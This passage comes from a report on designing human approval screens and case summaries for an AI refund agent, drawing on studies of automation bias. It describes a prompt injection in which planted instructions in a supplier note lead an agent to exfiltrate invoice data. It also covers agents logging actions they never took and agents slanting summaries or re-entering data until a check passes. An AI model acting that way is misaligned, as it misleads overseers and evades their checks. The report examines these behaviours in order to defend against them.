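Deciding before seeing an AI's answer doesn't always stop people from being influenced by it. In the experiments above, Choi's pension savers, Jones's students and Rosbach's pathologists all gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and many still moved towards it. None of those studies had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether deciding first helped.

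Even if deciding first changes no one's mind, it also gives the company a record of what the approver thought before seeing the recommendation. If the approver chose a repair and then switched to a $240 refund, the software can prompt them for the fact that led to the change. "The agent found an earlier complaint from week one" is a good answer. If the approver can't name a fact, they have probably deferred to the agent.

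Asking approvers to enter a first decision before they see the agent's recommendation takes time, so the company should do this only for requests where it is worth the time, such as those that need an exception to the policy. An approver who has to enter a first decision 90 times a day may start pressing Approve just to reveal the recommendation.

### Hiding only the doubtful recommendations

A company could show only the recommendations that are probably right. In the best test of this idea, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians in nine US states the records of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, a combination of these, or none. An AI model estimated how likely each condition was.

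Every clinician handled three patients without AI and then six with it. The screen showed 125 clinicians all of the model's predictions, while the other 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each doubtful prediction. The table gives the results for the conditions with doubtful predictions. Nearly all of those predictions were wrong.

| | No AI | Doubtful predictions shown | Doubtful predictions hidden |
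|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the bad predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about its level without AI, but missed treatment stayed 11 percentage points above its level without AI. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a hidden prediction meant only that the model was providing none, but Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some still took it as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the hidden ones.

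For refunds, unnecessary treatment corresponds to paying an unwarranted request, and missed treatment to refusing a warranted one. If approvers react like the clinicians, hiding doubtful recommendations would keep the unwarranted approval rate down but also lower the warranted approval rate. Approvers might instead take a missing recommendation as a sign that the agent had no objection.

The trial gave hiding predictions an unrealistic advantage, because Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which ones to hide. They hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, so about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A company doesn't know in advance which recommendations are wrong, so it would have to use warning signs, such as a closed return window, a contradiction in what the customer said, or different recommendations when the agent runs twice on the same chat. It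 would therefore hide some good recommendations and leave some bad ones visible.

Experience with such tools may help. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one and by only 2 among those who had, though the experienced group also differed in age and training. A company could train approvers on what a hidden recommendation means. It could also show a list of possible outcomes in place of the hidden recommendation, such as refund, repair, partial credit and refusal. In the coffee machine case, the approver would then still see repair as an option.

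### Asking for a written reason

Many companies ask for a reason only when someone overrules the system, which makes agreeing easier. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested a more even-handed rule on university students.

The students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and the other four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fake references or an irrelevant data source. One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

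Requiring students to give reasons lowered their acceptance of the flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%. Their acceptance of the sound ones was 81% without the requirement and 86% with it, a difference that may be due to chance. The requirement led students to reject more of the flawed suggestions without rejecting more of the sound ones, which is what a company wants from an approver.

Students who wrote reasons still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions. For every type of flaw, those who accepted mostly wrote vague approval, such as "it's reasonable", and some repeated the benefits that the AI had promised. Writing reasons also raised the typical time for all eight decisions from two minutes to almost five among students who didn't simply accept everything.

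A written reason helps only if the approver has something to check besides the summary. Students could compare each suggestion with their own draft, but an approver who has only the three-sentence summary could write "leaking since the first week" as a reason for the refund and feel that they had done the job.

A more specific question might work better than an empty box. For the coffee machine, the software could display, "Returns closed 11 days ago. Which fact justifies an exception, and where did you find it?" An approver who looks for the answer has a good chance of reaching message 17. The software need not show the question for a repair, because the warranty already covers it and no exception is needed.

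### When agreement is good evidence

When an approver agrees with the agent's recommendation to give a refund, the company may still have only one opinion. Suppose instead that the agent and the approver each choose correctly between a refund and a repair 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so they agree in 68% of cases and are right in 94% of those (64 of 68).

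Now suppose that the approver copies the agent in some cases and judges the others independently.

| How often the approver copies the agent | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | 94% |
| Half the time | 84% | 86% |
| Always | 100% | 80% |

When approvers copy the agent's recommendation more often, the agreement rate rises, but each agreement is weaker evidence that they judged the case themselves. This is another reason why a high approval rate, like the one in Project Vend, can't show by itself whether the approver was checking the requests at all.

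Hiding the agent's recommendation does not make the approver's judgment independent if the approver still relies on the agent's summary. If the agent missed a relevant message in the chat, an approver who decides from the summary will make the same mistake. Agreement between them is strong evidence that the decision is right only when the approver chose before seeing the recommendation and used facts that did not come from the agent, such as the system records or the chat itself.

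The approver must also be free to disagree. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets out a similar test for AI systems in research, where human approval has substance only if the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it to someone else. Whatever the screen shows, approval fails this test if the approver has 40 seconds per request and a target for clearing the queue.

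### Legal tests for significant decisions

Laws on automated decisions might affect how an insurer approves a large settlement, but they are unlikely to matter for a $240 refund. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. SCHUFA's score went to a separate company, so applying the ruling to an agent and an approver in the same firm would extend it, but an insurer whose approvers accept nearly every recommendation would still have reason to worry. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, define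 human involvement more concretely. The person must know how to interpret the system's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations cover significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare but don't name insurance, so an insurer should take legal advice on whether they cover its settlements. In both places, an approval based only on the agent's summary would be weak evidence that a person made the decision.

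## Laying out the approval screen so that claims can be checked

An approver who has 40 seconds for each request will compare the agent's account with the order or the chat only if the screen makes that quick. No published experiment appears to have compared approval screens for refunds. The closest experiment compared screens for approving other actions by AI agents, such as sending a file.

### An experiment with four approval screens

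*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that can look harmless on their own. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Planted instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so a person who sees only this last step has no reason to object.

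The researchers recruited 80 volunteers, assigned 20 to each of four screens, and had everyone approve or deny 12 requests. Half of the 960 decisions concerned requests that broke a restriction the user had set. The screens differed as follows:

- The first gave a short description of the action.
- The second gave the exact details, such as the file and the recipient.
- The third added the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done, in time order.
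- The fourth had the same facts as the third, organised around the consequence of approving.

On the fourth screen, participants read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. They still had to judge whether that broke the "summary totals only" rule.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
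|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when people saw the full log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points when they saw the reorganised version. Reorganising the facts may have had no effect on unsafe approvals. After adjusting for task type, workflow length and other factors, Hossain and colleagues estimate the difference at −7.9 points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8. There is slightly better evidence that reorganising the facts saved time, about five seconds per decision.

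A company whose approvers see three sentences should therefore add the missing facts before working on their arrangement. It should also allow for the extra time, since at 90 requests a day an approver would spend about 25 minutes with the short description and about 50 with the fourth screen.

The fourth screen did not help participants catch violations that depended on several earlier steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with it and 7 of 30 with the log. A refund request can also depend on earlier steps. For example, a customer might cite a promise that an earlier agent made after misreading a delivery scan. One sentence about the consequence may not be enough in such a case, and the approver may need to see each step.

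These results apply only loosely to refunds. The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory because they did not register it in advance. Half of the requests were bad, but an approver who rarely sees a bad request may start approving everything. None of the requests involved a customer dispute. The log contained every fact that participants needed, whereas in the refund case there is no record of when the coffee machine began to leak.

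Hossain and colleagues never showed participants a wrong consequence statement, and they say a study that does so is needed next. An older experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), suggests what might happen. People judged whether claims were true with an explanation from ChatGPT, with retrieved passages, or with no help. When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people who read it were right 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had the passages and 49% for people who had no help. Wrong explanations should be rarer now because ChatGPT has improved a great deal since 2023, but an approver who meets one may still be better off with the records.

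### Four principles, applied to refunds

The fourth screen follows four design principles, the first of which is to quote the user's original restriction word for word. On a refund screen, that means copying the clause that applies directly from the policy. The exact wording matters even more here than in the experiment, because most approvers did not write the policy and may not remember it.

Hossain and colleagues also built software that tracks an agent's actions and flags violations. Their tests support quoting the specific rule. The full version caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without the comparison to the user's own restriction, it caught 30, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 legitimate cases. A generic warning such as "large refund" is likely to be a similarly poor substitute for the rule itself.

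The second principle is to show the action exactly as the system will carry it out. For a refund, the screen should take the amount, the order and the payment method from the payment request, not from the agent's description. If the agent changes any of these after approval, the refund needs a new approval.

Exact details can still be useless to an approver if the screen doesn't explain their effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents working with users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, because they could otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a script also approves whatever the script contains. A refund approval screen should therefore show the effect, such as "pay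 the customer $240", with the order number and refund code in smaller type.

The third principle is that the screen should state the combined effect of the proposed action and earlier ones. If an agent gives one customer three $45 credits in a month, none would reach an approver because each is below the shop's $50 limit, even though they total $135. Software therefore has to add up recent concessions before it applies the limit, and the screen should show the total. The coffee machine request also looks different once the approver reads that it would be the customer's third refund in six months.

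The fourth principle is to link every claim to the record behind it and to show where evidence is missing. Hossain and colleagues' software reports "violation" and "unknown" as separate results, so it does not treat a lack of evidence as proof of guilt or innocence. Missing evidence needs its own place on the screen because people are bad at noticing it. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), omissions were harder to spot than contradictions or fabrications, both for people and for AI models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

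### When a better screen mainly adds confidence

Checklists and links can also make people more confident in a wrong decision. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

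In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once, using Magentic-UI's ordinary display of plans, actions, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

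Another participant ordered pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. An agent handling a refund could similarly log that it had checked the return window when it hadn't. Several participants also asked for an option besides accepting or rejecting the agent's proposal.

The second study tested three shorter displays of a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with clickable phrases, and a checklist of the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants identified it as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the checklist. The study used different tasks for each display, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. The checklist was also slow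 to use, taking participants about nine minutes per wrong answer.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An approver could make the same mistake if the refund screen lists "read the chat, looked up the order, checked the policy". This list belongs in the auditor's view because it shows which steps the agent took, but not whether the customer should get the $240 refund.

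For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants used both this screen and the ordinary display. Each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | Redesigned screen |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
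| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With so few people, chance could explain the differences in accuracy and speed. The evidence that misplaced confidence rose is slightly stronger, though the interval for that increase only just excludes zero.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green check marks were partly to blame. The redesigned screen gave each requirement a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross. The researchers assigned these marks by hand, based on the agent's reasoning, so an unmet requirement got a green check mark if that reasoning described it as met. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

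On a refund screen, the words "order record" beside the delivery date are therefore safer than a green tick.

### Whether people open links

In ordinary browsing, people almost never open the sources of an AI summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing of 900 US adults, who clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* presents this share of visits as a share of users.

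People click on references more when a researcher asks them to judge an answer, but still not often. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. With every system, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references, yet their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5.

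*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger experiment in which 308 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no style questions with an AI's help. The AI was wrong on half of the questions, and half of its answers came with links. Participants opened a link for about a quarter of the answers that had links, and 189 of the 308 never opened one.

Links can raise trust even when people rarely open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot anything they liked and rated its answers. Some answers had no citations, some had relevant ones, and some had citations taken at random from other people's questions. Participants checked the citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had them. They trusted answers more when there were citations, even random ones, though random citations raised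 trust less than relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

People who look at a source may not notice that it is bad. The large experiment in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found no sign that participants noticed invalid references, although those who saw references spent more time on the first task and clicked more.

Links still help somewhat. In the experiment with 308 people, when the AI gave a wrong answer and no explanation, 22% of participants got the question right without links and 32% with them. Across all the wrong answers that had links, people who opened one were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though this may be because more careful people are more likely to click. Nearly two-thirds of those who opened a link still accepted the wrong answer.

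A company can avoid much of the problem by putting the evidence itself on the screen. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people paid more attention to evidence that opened in place than to links leading elsewhere. In *Traceable Text* (2024), readers of AI summaries of medical records answered questions about the records significantly faster when they could jump from a phrase in the summary to its source passage.

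Faster checking can be less accurate, however. *HoT* (2025) tested AI answers with highlights linking them to facts in the question. People checked the highlighted answers about 15 seconds faster but were worse at recognising the wrong ones. An agent that highlights "leaking since the first week" could similarly draw the approver's attention away from message 17.

Contradictions deserve more prominence than ordinary evidence. Some of the wrong explanations in the 308-person experiment contradicted themselves. For example, one included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that put the share at about half. Participants went along with 70% of the self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of the consistent ones. Those contradictions were within a single paragraph, and two statements 14 messages apart are much easier to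 miss.

A confidence score is a poor substitute for any of this. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people about labels such as "85% confident". Some took the number as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One assumed that a very confident AI had already double-checked, so she would not need to. In their experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source labels had small effects on how people saw the chatbot that disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Approvers seldom learn whether the AI was right, so the effects might last for them.

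### A screen for the coffee machine

The screen below applies these findings to the $240 request. The case is invented, including the quotations from the policy and the chat.

| Row | What the approver reads | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Refund of $240 to the card used for the order | Payment request |
| Policy clause | "We accept returns within 30 days of delivery. For 12 months after delivery, we repair faults free of charge." | Policy text |
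| System records | Paid $240. Delivered 41 days ago. Two refunds to this customer in the past six months. | Order and payment data |
| Customer's claims | Message 3: "It has leaked since the first week." | Chat |
| Contradictions | Message 17: "It worked every morning until last Tuesday." Conflicts with message 3. | Chat; the agent identifies the conflict |
| Gaps | Photo: agent did not ask. Start of the leak: no record. Reasons for earlier refunds: none recorded. | Ordinary software, except for what the agent asked |
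| Consequence | If you approve, the shop pays $240, 11 days after returns closed. This would be the customer's third refund in six months. If you refuse, the customer can still have a free repair. | Template filled in from the rows above |

The approver reads fewer than 120 words, which takes about half a minute. This layout has no row for the agent's recommendation because the company may want to hold it back until the approver has decided.

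For the two chat rows, the agent supplies only the message numbers, and ordinary software copies the customer's words. This prevents the agent from misquoting the customer, although it can still choose the wrong message or overlook a relevant one. Clicking a message number opens the chat beside the table, with the surrounding messages visible, so the approver can check whether the quotation is fair. Software also selects the policy clause, based on the product and the kind of request, because an agent that the customer has persuaded might quote a clause about goodwill gestures and leave out the one about returns.

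The contradiction sits directly below the claim it conflicts with. An approver who never clicks on anything still reads both statements.

No row mentions the ill mother or the possible review, though both remain in the chat. A company that makes exceptions for hardship should add a row for it.

Below the table, the screen needs more buttons than "Approve" and "Deny". It could offer "repair under warranty", "refund $240", "offer another amount", "ask the customer" and "refuse". For the coffee machine, "repair under warranty" is the right choice.

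Nobody has tested this layout. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues supports adding the policy, the records and the exact amount. The evidence for the consequence row is weaker and doesn't rule out zero benefit.

### How the screen can fail

Approvers may stop opening the links after a few weeks of finding everything in order. The quotations keep the most important words visible, but they don't help when the agent has missed a contradiction and the row shows "none found". An approver can then catch the contradiction only by opening the chat anyway.

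*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests ways to detect this kind of decline. A company can track whether reviewers look for more evidence when the stakes are higher. It can also plant known errors and see who catches them. On the refund screen, a planted request might quote message 3 accurately but list no contradictions, although the linked chat contains one. Approvers who miss several of these may need a break, different work or more training.

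Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people start working towards whatever a company measures. Approvers who know the company counts their clicks can open every chat and close it unread. It is harder to fake catching planted errors, but the company must make sure that approving a case with a planted error doesn't send anybody money.

The screen can also become too crowded. Participants in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found errors faster, but several said the amount to check was overwhelming, and half found the screen hard to learn. In the four-screen experiment, scores on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 27 with the short description to 43 with the consequence screen. A company that needs to save space can collapse the routine records when all of them are within policy. It should keep contradictions and gaps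 visible, because an approver who doesn't know they exist has no reason to expand them.

Finally, showing approvers more facts also gives them more reasons to refuse. They approved 110 of 120 legitimate requests with the short description and 103 of 120 with the consequence screen. The drop is small and may be due to chance, but a shop with many legitimate requests would notice it.

Hossain and colleagues found a similar problem in software. When their monitoring program had incomplete records and blocked every action it was unsure about, the agent finished only 77% of its legitimate tasks. They propose sending uncertain cases to a person, along with a description of the missing evidence. On the refund screen that person is the approver, who can press "ask the customer" instead of refusing when evidence is missing. If the policy required a photo, the request would come back with the photo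 attached or with a note that the customer had not sent one.

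## Choosing who writes the case summary

On the approval screen for the coffee machine, software supplies the policy and the system records, but the agent still chooses which of the customer's messages to show and whether to report a contradiction. By then, the agent has exchanged 23 messages with a customer who wants $240. The company can leave this work to the agent, or it can use a second model that reads the chat afresh, two models that each argue one side, or a fixed template that software fills from the system records.

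No published experiment appears to have compared different writers of case summaries for refund requests. The evidence comes from studies of summaries of court decisions and history articles, handover reports, and bank loans.

| Author | What it removes | What it leaves | Extra cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent that dealt with the customer | Nothing | The customer's influence on the agent | None |
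| A second model that reads the chat afresh | The agent's instructions to help the customer | The customer's persuasive wording, which is still in the chat | About 3 cents and a few seconds |
| Two models that each argue one side | The risk that the approver hears only one side | The persuasive wording, and a new risk that weak claims look strong | About 6 cents, plus 25 cents of the approver's time |
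| A template filled from system records | The wording of the customer and the agent | Ignorance of anything that only the chat contains | Almost nothing, once staff have built it |

The model prices are invented but realistic. They are based on rates of $5 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $25 per million written, with 4,000 tokens of chat and policy and a 400-token summary. The approver earns $30 an hour and needs an extra half minute to read two arguments, which costs more than running both models.

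### How a role changes a summary

A support agent is usually told to help the customer, which makes it a little like the customer's lawyer. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, tested how such a role affects a summary. They had OpenAI's o1 model play several roles while summarising 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions, half in criminal law and half in private law. The model had to be impartial as a judge, but as a lawyer it had to pick out the arguments and facts that would help its client and answer the other side's likely points.

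To measure omissions, the researchers had another model, o3-mini, compare each version with an expert's summary from a Swiss law blog. o3-mini listed the missing legal points and scored each version from 0 (no bias) to 10 (high bias).

| Role | Average score |
|---|---|
| Judge | 6.48 |
| Prosecutor | 6.63 |
| Defence lawyer | 6.96 |
| Plaintiff's lawyer | 6.99 |
| Respondent's lawyer | 7.05 |

The lawyers' versions scored higher for omissions, but only by about half a point. Prosecutors scored close to judges, probably because their prompt required them to consider evidence on both sides, as Swiss law does. The rating prompt given to o3-mini also stated which role each summary was for, and this may have widened the gaps. Even the impartial judge scored 6.48, so a company that has a neutral author write the summary can expect to remove only a small part of the omissions.

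A further test added Meta's Llama 3.3. Two other models listed the facts in each decision and checked which ones each summary contained. The lawyers' summaries generally contained fewer facts than the judges'. Three people with Swiss legal training found the same pattern in summaries of 10 of the cases.

Summaries written without an assigned role were not neutral either. When the prompt was only "Please summarize the judgment", the summaries of criminal cases included facts that helped the defence at a rate almost 5 percentage points higher than facts that hurt it. In the defence-lawyer summaries, the gap was 1 to 4 points. These differences are small and vary a lot with how they are measured. Cho and colleagues suggest that a summary with no assigned role may lean towards the party that is seeking something or defending itself. In a refund dispute, that would be the customer.

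### A second model that reads the chat afresh

A second model can start with an impartial role and no instructions to please anyone. But it still reads everything the customer wrote, including the repeated pleas and the mention of an ill mother, as well as the agent's replies. If the agent wrote "I'm sorry it has leaked since the first week", the second model may treat that date as fact. If both run on the same underlying model, they may also miss the same problems, as Claudius and its manager did in Project Vend.

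A checklist gives the second model a narrower task than "summarise this chat". *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an AI assistant that checks court filings against each legal requirement in turn. A court can issue a default judgment when the defendant never responds, so the reviewer has papers from only one side, much like an approver. The assistant was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement, and people who used it matched or beat its accuracy on most of them. They caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some. An approver who never opens the chat would be less likely to catch such mistakes.

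The second model also needs instructions for handling conflicting statements. In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) tested four prompts for having a language model summarise conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles. The claims concerned the night attack that Vlad the Impaler led against an Ottoman army in 1462.

| Prompt | Neutrality (0 to 1) | Preservation of the conflict (0 to 1) |
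|---|---|---|
| Summarise the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the conflict and attribute each claim | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the standard prompt, the model often picked one side's version of events, such as whether the attack succeeded. An agent does much the same when it writes "leaking since the first week" and leaves out message 17.

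The perfect score is weak evidence, however, because the comparison covered one event and two articles, and a separate instance of a language model did the scoring. Creanga and colleagues also defined neutrality as attributing each side's claims without endorsing either, which is almost exactly what the top-scoring prompt told the model to do. The gap between 0.47 and the other three scores is more interesting than the order of those three, because it suggests that almost any instruction to take both accounts seriously is better than none.

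For refunds, the prompt needs two changes. It should tell the model to look for conflicts within one person's account as well as between sources, because the coffee machine customer contradicts themselves. It should also tell the model to give the system record when that record settles a question. If the customer says the machine arrived three weeks ago but the delivery scan is 41 days old, presenting this as an open disagreement would mislead the approver. Creanga and colleagues warn of the same danger, which they call false balance.

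Paired transcripts can show how much of the customer's persuasion still gets through to the second model, or to any other author.

### Loan officers with a successor

People report more honestly when they expect someone else to look at the same file. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, studied loan officers at a multinational bank in Argentina. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and rated its risk every month. A high-risk rating could therefore make the officer's earlier decisions look bad. An agent that has already sympathised with a customer or hinted at a refund is in a similar position when it writes the summary.

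The bank's rules recommended that no officer keep a firm for more than three years, so officers could see a handover coming. Hertzberg and colleagues' 2008 draft compares the default risk of firms rated 1 and 2, after allowing for the ratings that other banks gave them. At the end of an officer's second year with a firm, the ratings were of little use to the bank, because firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1. By the end of the third year, with a handover imminent, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default.

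Ratings also improved where the bank did not reassign the firm, so the prospect of a successor was enough. Officers had good reason to worry about a successor exposing bad news, because this damaged their careers two to four times as much as reporting it themselves. Those who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms.

An agent has no career to protect, so it may not write differently when it expects a successor. A company could test this by telling the agent that another model will review the chat, then checking whether the agent's summaries improve, but nobody appears to have published such a test. Without evidence that the warning alone improves summaries, the company has to actually carry out the review.

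A second model would take the successor's role, writing its own summary from the chat and the records without seeing the agent's. Software then compares the two. If the agent's summary dates a leak to the first week and the second model's lists two conflicting dates, the approver sees both, with the message numbers. The company also tracks these differences over time. If the agent keeps leaving out facts that hurt the customer's case, the company can change the agent's instructions, lower the amount it may grant without approval or replace the model. Unlike the loan officers, who adjusted their behaviour in advance, an agent changes only if the company acts on what it finds.

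A successor helps less when nobody can check who is right. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) argue in *Costs of Job Rotation* that rotation disciplines loan officers when there is hard, verifiable information about their work. When the information is soft, the bank can't tell whether to blame the officer or the successor, and both may put in less effort. The existence of message 17 is hard information because anyone can open the chat and read it, while whether the customer seems honest is soft. The second model should therefore report messages and dates and leave out its impression of the customer.

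### Reconciling the agent's report with the records

A company can also keep the agent's summary and check it against the system records. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for people who hand over unfinished work. Thirteen students played a game in which they fetched items and carried messages for five patients in different rooms. After 10 minutes they had to stop and write a report for a successor. The game logged their movements and deliveries, but not what the patients said to them.

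The system combines the report and the log in five steps:

1. Software turns the log into short facts, such as which patient received which medicine and when.
2. A language model rewrites the player's report as sentences in a fixed form, and software turns these into facts of the same kind.
3. The system matches people and places across the two sets. It labels each fact as confirmed by both sources, present in only one, or in conflict. If two facts conflict, it keeps both.
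4. Software removes facts that later events have overtaken. For example, a patient who has received the medicine no longer needs it.
5. Software groups the remaining facts by room and person, and a language model writes the new report from them.

Bishop and colleagues estimated how much effort a successor would waste because of the false information in each report. On their scale, finding out what one patient needs takes 30 units of effort.

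| Report | Wasted effort, median |
|---|---|
| Written from the log alone | 0 |
| Written by the five-step system | 46 |
| The player's own | 136 |
| Written by the same model from both sources in a single prompt | 180 |

The report written from the log alone had the least false information, but it saved a successor less effort than the five-step report because the log did not cover conversations. The single prompt saved about as much effort as the five steps, but the model repeated the players' mistakes and added new ones.

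These results come from GPT-4.1-mini, an older and cheaper model. With the newer GPT-5.6-terra, a single prompt did as well as the five steps, and the typical report contained no false information. A company with a current model may therefore not need the five steps to get an accurate summary, though they still produce a list of conflicts that an auditor can inspect. Nobody took over the game using any of the reports, so the study didn't test whether they would help a successor.

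In a refund case, the agent's summary corresponds to the player's report, and the system records correspond to the log. Comparing the two would catch a false "delivered 21 days ago" but not a false "leaking since the first week", because no record shows when the leak began. Bishop and colleagues had the same problem, since most of the false information that survived the five steps came from players' claims that the log could not confirm or contradict. To catch such claims, a company has to include the chat as a third source.

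The fourth step makes sense for a refund that was pending and has now been paid. Applied to the customer's statements, however, it would delete message 3 because message 17 came later, and the approver would not learn that the customer had changed their account of events. The software should replace outdated records but keep every version of what the customer said. It should also show the source of each fact, which the reports in the game did not do.

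### A template filled from system records

When a template produces the case summary, the customer has no writer to persuade. Similarly, the bank in Argentina had a second risk rating that a computer calculated from financial statements, collateral and repayment history. Hertzberg and colleagues found that this rating did not follow the three-year pattern in the officers' ratings.

For the coffee machine, a template might produce "Requested: $240 refund. Paid: $240. Delivered: 41 days ago. Returns closed: 11 days ago. Warranty: free repair, 12 months. Refunds in past six months: 2." An approver who read only this would probably choose the repair, which is the right decision. But they would make the same choice if the machine really had leaked since the first week, in which case an exception might be fair. A template alone suits requests that an approver can decide from the records, such as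 a refund for a returned parcel that is back in the warehouse. It will lower the warranted approval rate where a fair decision depends on what the customer said.

A field for the date of the fault would help, but somebody has to fill it in. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied a bank that based its lending decisions on hard information alone and rewarded loan officers for the volume of loans. When an application fell short of the cut-off, officers increasingly re-entered it until it passed. Loans that had taken more attempts were more likely to default.

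An agent could do the same without intending to cheat. If the software rejects "last Tuesday" as the date of the fault, an agent trying to complete the refund may go back to the chat, find "the first week" and enter that. The software should keep every entry and show the approver any that changed.

### A summary for and against the refund

A company can also have one model argue for the refund and another against it. The second model's task is to find evidence against the refund, such as message 17, which a general summary might leave out. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes a similar design for news. The system writes one summary that agrees with a claim, one that disagrees and one that merges the two. The paper reports readability scores for the summaries but doesn't properly test whether the merged one is balanced.

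In the Swiss study, the lawyers' versions tended to contain fewer facts than the judges', so two advocates might both leave out something that neither can use. Software should therefore supply the basic facts separately. For the coffee machine, the result could read:

> According to the records and policy, the customer paid $240, the machine arrived 41 days ago, and returns closed 11 days ago. The shop has given this customer two refunds in the past six months, and the warranty covers a free repair. Message 3 supports the refund because the customer says there that the machine has leaked since the first week. If so, the fault appeared while returns were open, and an exception may be fair. The chat contains no photo, but the agent did not ask for one. Message 17 weighs against the refund because the customer says there that the machine worked every morning until last Tuesday. If so, the fault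 appeared weeks after delivery, and there is no reason for an exception.

### Whether two arguments make a weak claim look strong

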